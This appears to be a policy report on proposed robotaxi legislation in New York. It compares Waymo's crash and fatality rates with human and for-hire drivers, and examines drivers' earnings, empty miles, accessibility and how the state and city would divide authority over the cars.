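In July 2026, two New York groups published a report comparing Waymo's cars with professional drivers. The groups were Open Plans, the street-safety group that had asked for stricter terms in February, and a Hunter College research program under Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner who once drove a taxi. According to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), the groups concluded that Waymo's cars were in crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the rate of New York City's for-hire vehicles. In Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Schwartz said the city's taxi and app drivers "may in fact be safer per mile."

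Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles since 2020, or 0.014 per million miles. The for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in 2025, or 0.009 per million miles.

Three crashes were too few to support the headline even if the data had been right. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to the report's own 95% confidence intervals, which were 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet. The for-hire interval falls entirely within Waymo's. The report conceded that the two rates might be comparable, but *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) quotes a passage from it that calls Waymo's rate "significantly higher."

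The worse problem was the figure of 16, which was based on a narrower definition of serious injury than the citywide figure. For all vehicles in the city, the authors used police records and a broad definition that included fractures and concussions. This gave 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury, of which 252 were fatal, a ratio of about 13 to 1. For the for-hire fleet, they used Taxi and Limousine Commission records, where the nearest category was "critical" injury, one that threatens life or is likely to disable someone for a long time. This gave 16 crashes, against 15 fatal ones.

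Those numbers leave out most of the fleet's serious injuries. Taken literally, they would mean that taxi and app drivers almost never seriously hurt anyone without killing someone. They also produced the report's claim that for-hire drivers were 14 times safer than typical ones, which should have been a warning that the count was incomplete.

City Journal made a rough correction by assuming that for-hire vehicles cause serious injuries and deaths in the same proportion as other traffic. On that assumption, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, or 0.11 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 87% lower.

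Waymo complained about the analysis, and the authors retracted the safety section within days, citing discrepancies between city agencies' data and definitions. A few weeks later, their revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. The 87% figure matches the rough correction, which suggests that the mismatched definitions were the main error.

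The first version also found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes overall, so the robotaxis' advantage in ordinary injury crashes was never really in dispute. The retraction reversed only the finding about the most serious ones.

The revised comparison still has a weakness because it compares Waymo's record in other cities with that of drivers in New York, where speeds are lower and there are many pedestrians. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher objected in July to applying results from one place to another. His objection applies equally to the revised comparison, which now favors Waymo.

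It is also unclear whether professional drivers are safer than other drivers. Schwartz says they crash less per mile. But in the original report's figures for injury crashes, Uber and Lyft drivers did slightly worse than other New York drivers, and yellow-cab drivers did worse still. Part of the difference may be due to the stricter crash-reporting rules for professionals. The city could settle this by using one definition of serious injury for every vehicle.

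Schwartz has since taken about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco and told Nessen he felt "completely safe." He expects robotaxis to eventually be clearly safer than professional drivers, but he doubts that ten competing companies would all keep to the speed limit as Waymo does. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record "encouraging" and asks the state or city to require a comparison with for-hire drivers before licensing any company.

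### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful one.

In 2022 about 1.34 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been involved in:

1.34 × 2.713 ≈ 3.6 deaths

The national rate has fallen since, to about 1.2 in 2024, which would give 3.3.

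Waymo's driverless cars have been in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla traveling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. In the other crash, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider. Nobody blamed Waymo for either death, but leaving them out would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because the human rate also includes deaths that a careful driver could not have prevented.

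Two deaths is fewer than the 3.6 expected at the average human driver's rate, but the difference could easily be luck. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as average drivers, two or fewer deaths would still happen about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval around a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifteenth of the human rate to twice it.

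Waymo compares somewhat better against a more closely matched benchmark, the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes. Deaths per mile understate how often a given car is in a fatal crash, because one crash can involve several vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, Waymo's mileage would be expected to produce six such involvements. The probability of two or fewer happening by chance would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

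Waymo's cars are very unlikely to be several times deadlier than human drivers, but the deaths alone do not prove that they are safer. If the cars halve the death rate, the difference will start to be distinguishable from chance at around a billion miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could reach that total within a few years. Until then, the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Cars that avoid so many serious crashes probably avoid some fatal ones too.

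A low crash rate makes a city safer only if robotaxi trips replace human driving. Waymo's injury rate is a little under a fifth of the benchmark, so its cars could drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the subway, the robotaxi trip replaces no driving and only adds risk. When Streetsblog (2026) asked whether Waymo had helped any city get closer to eliminating traffic deaths, Anthony Perez, its policy manager for the Northeast, said the company was contributing to fewer crashes where it operated and wanted to draw people out of their own cars.

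### Failures and federal investigations

Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year, some after the company had changed its software to prevent them. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to install another software fix. Waymo cars illegally passed more school buses in Austin in January, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, began its own inquiry.

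The passes hurt nobody, and human drivers often break the same law. But every Waymo runs much the same software, so a mistake in it can recur across the fleet until engineers fix it. The first fix may not work, as happened in Austin.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic until the company suspended service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them. An ice storm that cut power in Buffalo could cause the same problem when ambulances were already struggling to get through.

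In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The nine-year-old had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated using a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That estimate may be right, but it covers only how fast the car reacted. NHTSA also wanted to know whether the car should already have been going more slowly, since children were arriving for school and a crossing guard was nearby. The NTSB is investigating this crash too.

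Waymo's crash figures also leave out freeways, so its good record on city streets doesn't show that it would be safe on the New York State Thruway. Its trouble in freeway construction zones, which led to California's ban, is likewise weak evidence about its safety on city streets.

The worst failures so far involved companies other than Waymo. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programs later shut down. These cases matter for New York because Hochul's pilot would have been open to any company that met the state's conditions, and Waymo's record does not show how safe its competitors are. Nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate on the same basis as Waymo's, because Cruise did not publish the necessary mileage.

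### Whether the results would hold upstate

New York has very little crash evidence of its own. Waymo ran a supervised test of eight cars in New York City, by day, from August 2025 to March 2026, and the city received no reports of collisions during it, according to Vital City, a New York policy journal. This is only weak evidence of safety because the test was small. If each car had covered 100 miles a day, the test would have totaled about 170,000 miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have averaged fewer than one injury crash over that distance.

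For most of upstate New York, the larger gap in the safety data is snow. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety figures get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark includes it. In the IIHS study, 62 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on dry roads. Another limit, according to analysts, is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and much of upstate is rural.

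Snow makes driving harder for software. Slush can cover the sensors, and falling flakes scatter the laser pulses that many AVs use to measure distance. Snow also hides lane markings, and plowed banks narrow the street so that its shape no longer matches the car's map.

Snow also reduces tire grip, which no sensor can fix. The distance a car needs to brake is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, g is gravity and μ is the grip between tires and road. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 30 feet on dry pavement (μ = 0.7) and 105 feet on packed snow (μ = 0.2). A computer that reacts half a second faster than a person saves 18 feet on either surface, which is more than half the braking distance on dry pavement but only about a sixth on snow. A robotaxi in snow would have to rely more on slowing down early and less on quick reactions.

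Waymo should keep some of its safety advantage in winter, because its cars avoid the drunk, distracted and impatient driving that people do year-round. Robotaxis would probably still be safer than the average driver on a cleared road in Syracuse. How they would perform in a lake-effect storm is much harder to predict.

Waymo's winter tests in Buffalo, with a person at the wheel, can show its engineers how the sensors and brakes perform in winter conditions, but its safety figures cover only driverless miles and so exclude these tests. Denver should provide better evidence, because the winter of 2026–27 is Waymo's first with public passengers in a city with regular snow. Denver typically gets much less snow than Buffalo, Rochester or Syracuse, and its snow tends to melt sooner, so a good safety record there would be more encouraging for Albany than for Syracuse.

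Averaging the Denver results over a whole winter could make robotaxis look safer than they are, because the average could compare robotaxis in easier weather with human drivers in all weather. Waymo can take its cars off the road when a storm arrives, while nurses and plow drivers still have to get to work. A fair test would compare crashes per mile in the same weather, but the annual mileage data behind Waymo's benchmark do not allow that.

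Testing whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers in snow would not take an enormous number of miles. At Waymo's current benchmark rate, human drivers would have seven or eight injury crashes in two million miles. If robotaxis had two or fewer over two million miles of snowy roads, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. New York could ask for that evidence, with mileage broken down by weather, before it let any company carry passengers through an upstate winter.

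## Effects on drivers' work, traffic and access

Evidence on how robotaxis affect drivers' work, traffic and access is more limited than evidence on crashes, and almost all of it comes from cities that are warmer or denser than upstate New York.

### How many people drive for hire

At the end of 2025, 179,670 people held a New York City license to drive taxis and other for-hire vehicles, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The city had about 118,000 licensed vehicles, so many license holders must share a car or seldom drive. Bhairavi Desai of the Taxi Workers Alliance warned that autonomous vehicles would deprive "hundreds of thousands" of families of their main livelihood, which is more families than the city has licensed drivers.

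By a rough estimate, 38,000 people drive full time in New York City, not counting those who drive mostly for Lyft or for car services. Uber reports that on average more than 31,000 drivers worked at least 32 hours a week on its platform in the city in 2025. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (2026) estimates that 60–65% of yellow-cab drivers work full time. It also lists more than 6,300 wheelchair-accessible taxis, over 58% of the active fleet, which implies nearly 11,000 active taxis. If each has one driver, 6,500 to 7,000 yellow-cab drivers work full time.

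Full-time app drivers had median earnings of about $61 an hour before taxes and expenses, up from $46 in 2019, and full-time yellow-cab drivers earned about the same. A typical medallion owner pays around $25,000 a year toward the vehicle and the medallion loan, plus the cost of fuel and insurance. The loan payments stay the same when business is slow, so a 5% fall in fares reduces what the driver keeps by more than 5%.

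The commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) puts median earnings for all app drivers in the city, including part-timers, at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week. At $61 an hour, that is 18 to 23 hours of work, so the typical app driver probably does not drive full time. Many who do would have trouble replacing the income.

The number of drivers in the rest of the state is much less certain, because no single agency licenses them as the commission does in the city. In January the Black Car Fund and its allies said Hochul's plan put "tens of thousands" of driving jobs at risk across the state. That number is believable for New York City, but they did not say how many of the jobs were in the area the plan covered.

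### Drivers' pay where robotaxis run

Gridwise, a company that tracks app drivers' earnings, has compared cities with robotaxis to the country as a whole. The table shows how drivers' hourly pay changed over two overlapping years, as the website The Rideshare Guy reported in *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*.

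| Place | July 2024 to July 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | about +1.8% |

Pay in all three cities did worse than the national figure in both periods, as it would if robotaxis were taking riders. But the gap narrowed in a year when Waymo quadrupled its rides, according to Quartz. If robotaxis had caused most of the gap, it would probably have widened. Austin is another reason for doubt, because hourly pay there fell 5.3% in the first period, when Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city.

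Drivers in five robotaxi cities also made 5.32% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a 2.56% drop nationwide, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026). Some of their riders may have switched to Waymo, but more drivers competing for the same riders would also have reduced trips per hour.

Newer Gridwise figures look better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. The median price of a ride there stayed at $16.95, but the app companies cut their median fee per trip from $3.10 to $1.64. Across the five robotaxi cities, bonuses rose from 50 cents a trip to $1.43, while other incentives shrank. Uber and Lyft may have paid more to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. Gridwise cautions that it cannot separate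 the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Quarterly earnings can also rise because people drive longer hours.

Figures on pay also leave out people who never got the work. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in June that the company was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect the earnings of those it had, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). He has also said that drivers in those cities are making more money, which could be true even if the total amount of driving work is shrinking. Atlanta's drivers' union says its members have earned less since Waymo arrived in June 2025, but its evidence is anecdotes and screenshots, and it acknowledges that higher gas and insurance costs may be partly to blame.

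The record of Uber's effect on taxi drivers is longer. *Driving the Gig Economy*, by Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit once ride-hailing reached their city, while high earners mostly stayed. Taxi drivers' earnings fell in cities that did not limit the size of the taxi fleet, but fell less or not at all in more heavily regulated cities. Perhaps the owners of scarce permits bore much of the loss there, as New York's medallion owners did.

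The evidence so far is consistent with drivers losing a modest share of trips to robotaxis, and it does not show a collapse in pay. A pilot in one upstate city could have measured these effects better than Gridwise can, if the state had recorded drivers' hours and pay before the first robotaxi arrived and tracked a similar city without robotaxis for comparison. New York City already requires Uber and Lyft to submit data on drivers' pay, so the companies know how to report it.

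### A pilot upstate and a fleet in New York City

Waymo's cars each provide about 20 rides a day, judging from its half a million weekly rides and the 3,500 cars it had in July. App cars in New York City averaged about eight a day in 2025, when some 82,000 of them made 243 million trips. Many of them are on the road only part of the day. One robotaxi can therefore carry as many riders as two or three app cars.

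At that rate, 100 robotaxis upstate would provide 2,000 rides a day, as many as about 250 of the city's app cars. Drivers would lose fewer rides than that if some passengers would otherwise have stayed home, and upstate's longer distances would probably reduce the number of rides per car. The loss would be small statewide, but if all 100 cars were in Syracuse, they could take a large part of the local trade. Hochul's bill did not cap the number of robotaxis.

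Drivers' larger fear was a later expansion into New York City. Robotaxi companies would need about 33,000 cars to carry every app ride there. Waymo plans to have 20,000 across all its markets by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). A quarter of that fleet could carry about 15% of the city's app rides. That would not end the occupation, but it would hurt drivers with loans to repay, and the fleet could keep growing.

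The city could slow such growth through its Taxi and Limousine Commission, which limits the number of for-hire vehicles and offers new licenses only for wheelchair-accessible ones. In its February review, the commission decided that more licenses would not benefit the industry or the city. Whether the cap would apply to robotaxis would depend on the state law that allowed them.

### New jobs and compensation for drivers

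Waymo told Oregon legislators that its presence in San Francisco in 2024 created or supported 2,100 jobs with a combined income of $230 million a year. The count includes jobs in other industries, such as tourism and food service. The average income is about $110,000, so the total probably includes many engineers and managers, and a service in Rochester would need few of them. Waymo's training efforts are small so far. In February it announced 28 scholarships for technicians, shared among at least eight cities, including New York (*Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing*, 2026).

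The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for grants and job training for displaced drivers. It also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at the airport, where drivers find much of their work. A bill in Washington, D.C., would charge robotaxi companies 15 cents for every mile a car travels and split the revenue between public transit and drivers who face job losses, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026). Waymo said it supported the aim of funding programs for displaced workers.

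Fees of this size would not replace a driver's income. A fleet of 100 robotaxis providing 2,000 rides a day would raise $365,000 to $730,000 a year at Atlanta's proposed rates. Split among 250 drivers, that is about $1,500 to $2,900 each, or one or two weeks of a New York City app driver's median gross earnings. Paying each of them $50,000 a year would require a fee of about $17 a ride, close to the whole fare.

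Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. If it went only to the 31,000 people who drive for Uber at least 32 hours a week in New York City, each would get about $645. That could help pay for a course and might be enough for someone already planning to leave driving, but it would make little difference to a 60-year-old with a medallion loan.

### Miles without passengers

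Every taxi drives some miles empty, on its way to a pickup or to a busier part of town. Electric robotaxis also have to drive empty to a depot to charge, as *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) points out. These empty miles add to traffic.

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage. The companies have kept most of the details confidential, but the monthly totals are public. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) uses these totals to study 86.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the state from August 2023 through December 2025. Passengers were aboard for 53.6% of those miles. The share rose from 36% in the first month to 55–57% by mid-2025 and has stayed there since, so the cars still drive about 44% of their miles without passengers.

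David Zipper, who writes about transport, told Streetsblog California (2026) that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels. Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, said in July that its empty driving in California was decreasing as the company used its cars more efficiently. Abdelhalim found that empty miles per ride did fall, from 5.1 to about 2.8. But as a share of total miles, they had stopped falling by the end of 2025.

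Human-driven app cars in New York City drive 0.49 miles empty for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.71 for Waymo's cars in California, according to the July report by Hunter College's transportation program and Open Plans, which Streetsblog NYC (2026) covered. A Waymo therefore drives 14.8% farther than an app car to carry a passenger one mile (1.71 miles versus 1.49). Open Plans concludes that replacing the city's app cars with robotaxis would, as things stand, increase driving and congestion.

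The gap could be smaller upstate. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that app drivers elsewhere do more than 40% of their driving without a paying passenger, which is close to Waymo's share. New York City's drivers do less of their driving empty because their next passenger is often nearby.

The effect on traffic depends on how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have traveled. A fleet that drives a share *e* of its miles empty must drive *P* / (1 − *e*) miles to carry passengers *P* miles. If *e* is 0.44 and the fleet drives 2.8 empty miles per ride, as in California, the average ride takes about 6.4 miles of driving, including 3.6 with the passenger aboard. At those rates, a 100-car fleet providing 2,000 rides a day would drive about 12,700 miles to carry passengers about 7,100 miles.

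| How the passengers would otherwise have traveled | Miles driven without robotaxis | Miles added per day |
|---|---|---|
| In their own cars | 7,100 | 5,600 |
| In app cars that drive empty as often as New York City's | 10,600 | 2,100 |
| By bus, on foot or not at all | 0 | 12,700 |

The bottom row assumes that the buses run anyway. Even then, the extra driving would be hard to notice across a region. Monroe County, which includes Rochester, has about 750,000 people. If each drove only 13 miles a day, half the national average, the daily total would be nearly ten million miles, and the robotaxis would add about 0.13%. People who live beside the depot might notice the extra traffic, but the pilot would not have slowed Rochester's traffic as a whole.

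New York City has less spare road space. The Hunter College report estimated that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if they took no rides from existing cars. If all their passengers would otherwise have used ride-hailing cars, the report's ratios imply an increase of about 38,000 miles a day.

Parking could change those numbers considerably. In California, robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked. The report estimated that if they could park for only 25% of that time in New York City, they would drive roughly 62,000 more miles a day. A study cited by Streetsblog NYC (2026) found that keeping AVs from waiting at the curb raised their daily mileage by nearly 60%. Buffalo and Syracuse have far more spare parking than Manhattan, so those cities could mostly solve this problem by setting aside some spaces.

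D.C.'s proposed fee would also discourage empty driving, because it applies to every mile. Based on the California figures, a company would pay about 95 cents a ride, including 42 cents for the miles driven empty. Atlanta's fee would be the same however far the car drove empty. Manhattan's congestion toll provides some evidence that charges affect traffic. In its first ten months, 11% fewer vehicles entered the tolled area, according to figures in the commission's February review.

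### Trips that people would not otherwise take

Robotaxis could also lead people to travel more. A person who can read or sleep on the way may put up with a longer commute, and cheap rides could draw passengers off buses. In March, Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reported on an attempt to estimate the total effect. Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, two engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, had combined the results of about 25 earlier studies on the effects of widespread AV use.

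On average, the studies predicted a 5.95% rise in total miles driven. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026), the university's account of the work, reports increases of about 5.3% for shared AVs such as robotaxis and 6.9% for unshared AVs. Mattingly told Vox that such increases would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming key intersections. That is plausible in a city where roads are already near capacity, because a few more cars can cause long delays, but much of upstate has more room for extra traffic.

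The weakness of the 5.95% figure is that the studies behind it are mostly simulations, an objection Riggs raises in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*. A simulation has to assume how much more people will travel when travel gets easier, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. California's mileage reports cannot show how much more people travel, because they record where the cars went but not what the passengers would have done without them.

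A pilot could have supplied the missing data fairly cheaply. The state could have required the mileage reports that California gets and a short in-app survey asking riders how they would have made the trip otherwise. The answers would have mattered to both sides. If a blind woman in Rochester goes out at night because a robotaxi will take her, her trip adds to traffic, but it is also the kind supporters want robotaxis to make possible.

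### Whether companies would serve the gaps

Supporters of the pilot mostly used examples to describe the gaps in upstate transport. Syracuse, Rochester and Buffalo all have public buses, and Buffalo also has a light-rail line, so the worst gaps in these cities are late at night and far from the main routes. Federal rules require paratransit only within three-quarters of a mile of a bus route, and only while the buses run. A disabled person who works nights or lives farther out may have neither a bus nor paratransit.

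It is harder to say how well cabs and app drivers already fill those gaps. In New York City, where the commission tracks waits by borough, the average wait for an Uber or Lyft was 5.4 minutes in January. Supporters offered no such figures for Syracuse or Buffalo, so it is unclear whether Senator Cooney's trouble finding a driver before dawn is typical.

The cost of starting a service makes small cities unattractive. *Aligning Autonomous Vehicles with Sustainability Goals*, a Great Plains Institute guide for local governments, estimates that a launch in a new city can take up to two years and cost $15 million to $30 million. At Bay Area fares, a 100-car fleet providing 2,000 rides a day would take in about $14 million a year. A one-year pilot would not have recovered even the lower estimate, let alone the cost of running the cars. A company would have needed to expect many years of business,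 which the bill as printed allowed but the governor's memorandum did not.

Ride-hailing companies have also concentrated on big cities. In California, nearly two-thirds of app rides took place in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego counties. The institute notes that these counties have only 5% of the state's land, but they also have over a third of its people. Including visitors' trips, they had nearly twice as many rides per resident as the state average.

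Uber and Lyft can serve areas with few riders without buying cars for them. A part-time driver in a small town can turn on the app for the Saturday-night rush and then go home, but a robotaxi costs its owner money all week. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers found ride-hailing platforms are still more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi fleets. The platforms' advantage is probably greatest in the places where supporters hoped robotaxis would help most.

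Small, cold places can get self-driving service when public bodies organize it. According to the institute, state and local partners designed a pilot in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, around the community's needs and later turned it into a continuing service. Hochul's bill did nearly the opposite: a company would have paid to apply and chosen where to run. The DMV could have made service in neglected areas a condition of approval, but it might then have had no applicants.

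Lower fares would help fill the gaps too, but robotaxis are not yet cheaper. In the Bay Area, Waymo rides averaged $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to price data in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. The price difference has been narrowing, and a Waymo passenger has no driver to tip. Still, commuting both ways five days a week at Waymo's average fare would cost nearly $200. A robotaxi could be worth the fare for a hospital appointment, but few people on low wages could afford to take one to work every day.

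Using robotaxis only to reach a bus or train would be cheaper. Waymo's *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) announced credits in September for Bay Area riders who connect their rides with public transit. This approach suits a region with frequent trains but would be less useful to a night-shift worker in Syracuse whose last bus has already left.

### Blind passengers and wheelchair users

Blind people have the strongest case for robotaxis of any group that supported the pilot, because they cannot drive and some drivers refuse their guide dogs. Waymo's app works with screen readers and can choose pickup points that reduce walking. A robotaxi has no driver who might walk a passenger to the right door, but many passengers would accept that for a ride that reliably comes.

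Wheelchair users would gain much less from the cars Waymo mostly uses. Its electric Jaguars have no ramp, so a person who cannot move from a wheelchair to a car seat cannot ride in one. New York City has more than 13,500 wheelchair-accessible taxis and for-hire vehicles, and dispatchers must meet at least 90% of requests for an accessible for-hire vehicle within ten minutes. Reaching that level of service took years of rules and subsidies, and drivers and owners bore much of the cost.

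Upstate, robotaxis could leave some wheelchair users without a ride if they put a local cab company out of business and that company ran the only accessible van in town. According to the Great Plains Institute, Detroit contracted with the AV company May Mobility for free autonomous shuttles for older and disabled residents, rather than relying on the market.

To find out whether a pilot was filling gaps, the state would have needed to know where rides began and ended, how long people waited, and how often the service turned down requests or shut down because of snow. It would have needed separate figures for wheelchair users, since a short average wait can hide that some people cannot get a ride at all.

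## Who should decide, and what happened after the withdrawal

Hochul's bill left the commissioner of motor vehicles to judge whether a community wanted robotaxis. Other bills would divide that power differently between the state and its cities. The choice matters more in New York than in most states, because over 40% of the state's residents live in New York City, which has its own taxi regulator.

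### Three ways to divide the authority

Senator Jeremy Cooney's New York State Senate bill S.344-B, *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), would make the DMV the only state agency in charge of driverless cars and stop most local governments from adding rules. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal's S.2688, a 2025 Senate bill with the same title, would have the Taxi and Limousine Commission license robotaxis in New York City.

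| | Hochul's pilot | Cooney's S.344-B | Hoylman-Sigal's S.2688 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a company gets in | The commissioner of motor vehicles approves it | It files a police plan and proof of insurance with the DMV | The Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses each car as a taxicab |
| Local say outside New York City | The company shows local support | None | Not covered |
| New York City | Excluded | Included, but the city may write its own rules | The commission writes the rules |

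Cooney's bill would make it easiest for companies to start operating. They would not need a permit, so the DMV could not refuse or revoke one. Under Hochul's proposal, the commissioner could have rejected an applicant for any reason. Cooney's bill would treat the software as the licensed driver and make the car's owner liable for traffic violations. The cars would have to be able to obey traffic law "when reasonable to do so."

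Each car would need two kinds of sensor that could still track obstacles if its cameras failed, a condition that could decide which companies compete. Waymo's cars have radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, so they apparently would not qualify.

The argument for a single set of rules is strongest where a short trip crosses several boundaries. New York has about 1,500 cities, towns and villages, and a ride from Albany to Troy can pass through Menands and Watervliet. If each municipality could set its own fees and equipment standards, a company might serve only the largest ones. Also, few villages could judge whether a car's software was safe.

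But local governments know their own streets, including where parents double-park outside a school. S.344-B would bar local "taxes, fees, or other requirements" that apply specifically to driverless cars. A city could still enforce its ordinary parking rules, but it apparently could not cap the number of robotaxis downtown or charge them for driving around empty. Those decisions require much less technical knowledge than approving the software, and their effects are mostly local. It would make sense for the state to approve the cars and for cities to decide how many may use crowded streets.

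S.344-B gives that kind of power only to cities of five million or more, which means New York City. Buffalo, Rochester and Syracuse would get none, although Hochul wanted to start upstate. New York City's exception overrides both the bill's ban on local rules and its clause exempting driverless cars from the one-hand rule, so the city could perhaps require a person at the wheel. A company would probably argue that the power to regulate "the operation" of driverless cars does not include the power to prohibit them.

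A robotaxi company would also have to pay $5 million to enter New York City and $1 million a year after that. The money would fund training for people who hold a Taxi and Limousine Commission license. About 180,000 people hold one, so the entry payment comes to about $28 per person and the annual payment to less than $6. The bill directs the money to the city's "department of motor vehicles," but the city has no such department.

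S.2688 would give the city more control over the robotaxi business. The commission would have to decide how many robotaxis to license and how many one company could hold. It would also set safety and insurance standards, decide whether the cars must be wheelchair-accessible, and collect the mileage, fare, and pickup and drop-off points of every trip. It could suspend a license only after notice and a hearing, a protection Hochul's bill did not offer companies.

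However, S.2688 would not make driverless taxis legal by itself. It would bar autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers for hire in the city without a taxicab license, but it would not lift the one-hand rule, so a licensed company would still need another state law before it could remove the driver.

The commission could issue these licenses only to owners of taxi medallions. The city has about 13,600 medallions, but robotaxi companies would need roughly 33,000 cars to carry all of its app rides. If each robotaxi needed its own medallion, human drivers would keep much of the work.

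Vital City published an essay this summer supporting a similar rule that would require companies to buy or lease existing medallions. Gale Brewer's City Council bill, Int. 94, proposes something like it. Medallions once sold for over $1 million and later fell below $200,000, so new buyers could help owners recover some of what they lost to Uber. Payments would also grow with the robotaxi fleet, unlike a lump sum from Waymo.

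But the money would often go to the wrong people. The essay acknowledges that fleets and lenders now hold thousands of medallions, many of them taken from drivers who could not repay their loans. The more than 80,000 people who drive for the apps each month without owning a medallion would need separate help, such as a fund paid for by a charge on each robotaxi ride.

City licensing could also send robotaxis where they would be more useful. Vital City cites a 2016 estimate that 43% of residents outside Manhattan lived beyond a reasonable walk from the subway. It suggests requiring companies to serve those areas before they may operate in central Manhattan, where they could earn more. The DMV could impose the same condition, but the commission already regulates taxis in those neighborhoods and has more reason to care about the result.

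Both sides can cite the city's experience with Uber. The commission eventually imposed minimum pay for drivers and a limit on vehicles, and Uber stayed, which suggests that companies will accept strict terms to reach New York's passengers. But a city can set terms much more easily before a company has riders to mobilize. In 2015, when the city first considered a limit, Uber added a "de Blasio mode" to its app, named after the mayor, which warned riders of 25-minute waits. Khalifeh (2026) recalls in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that the Council did not pass the limit that year and the number of Uber cars grew to more than 80,000.

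### New York City's test permit

New York City already had some authority over tests because it requires its own permit as well as the state's. In August 2025, Mayor Eric Adams's administration let Waymo test up to eight cars with safety operators in parts of Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn until late September, according to WABC's *Waymo to begin testing self-driving cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn* (2025).

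The city later extended the permit, most recently from the end of December to 31 March 2026, City & State (2025) reported. That left the next decision to Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January. Mamdani had gone on hunger strike with taxi drivers in 2021 to win relief from their medallion debts, and he campaigned on that record.

Waymo's DMV permit expired on the same day as its city permit, according to The City's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). The city requires a company to get the state permit first, so Mamdani could not have kept the test going by himself in April. Waymo could still collect data with cars driven by people.

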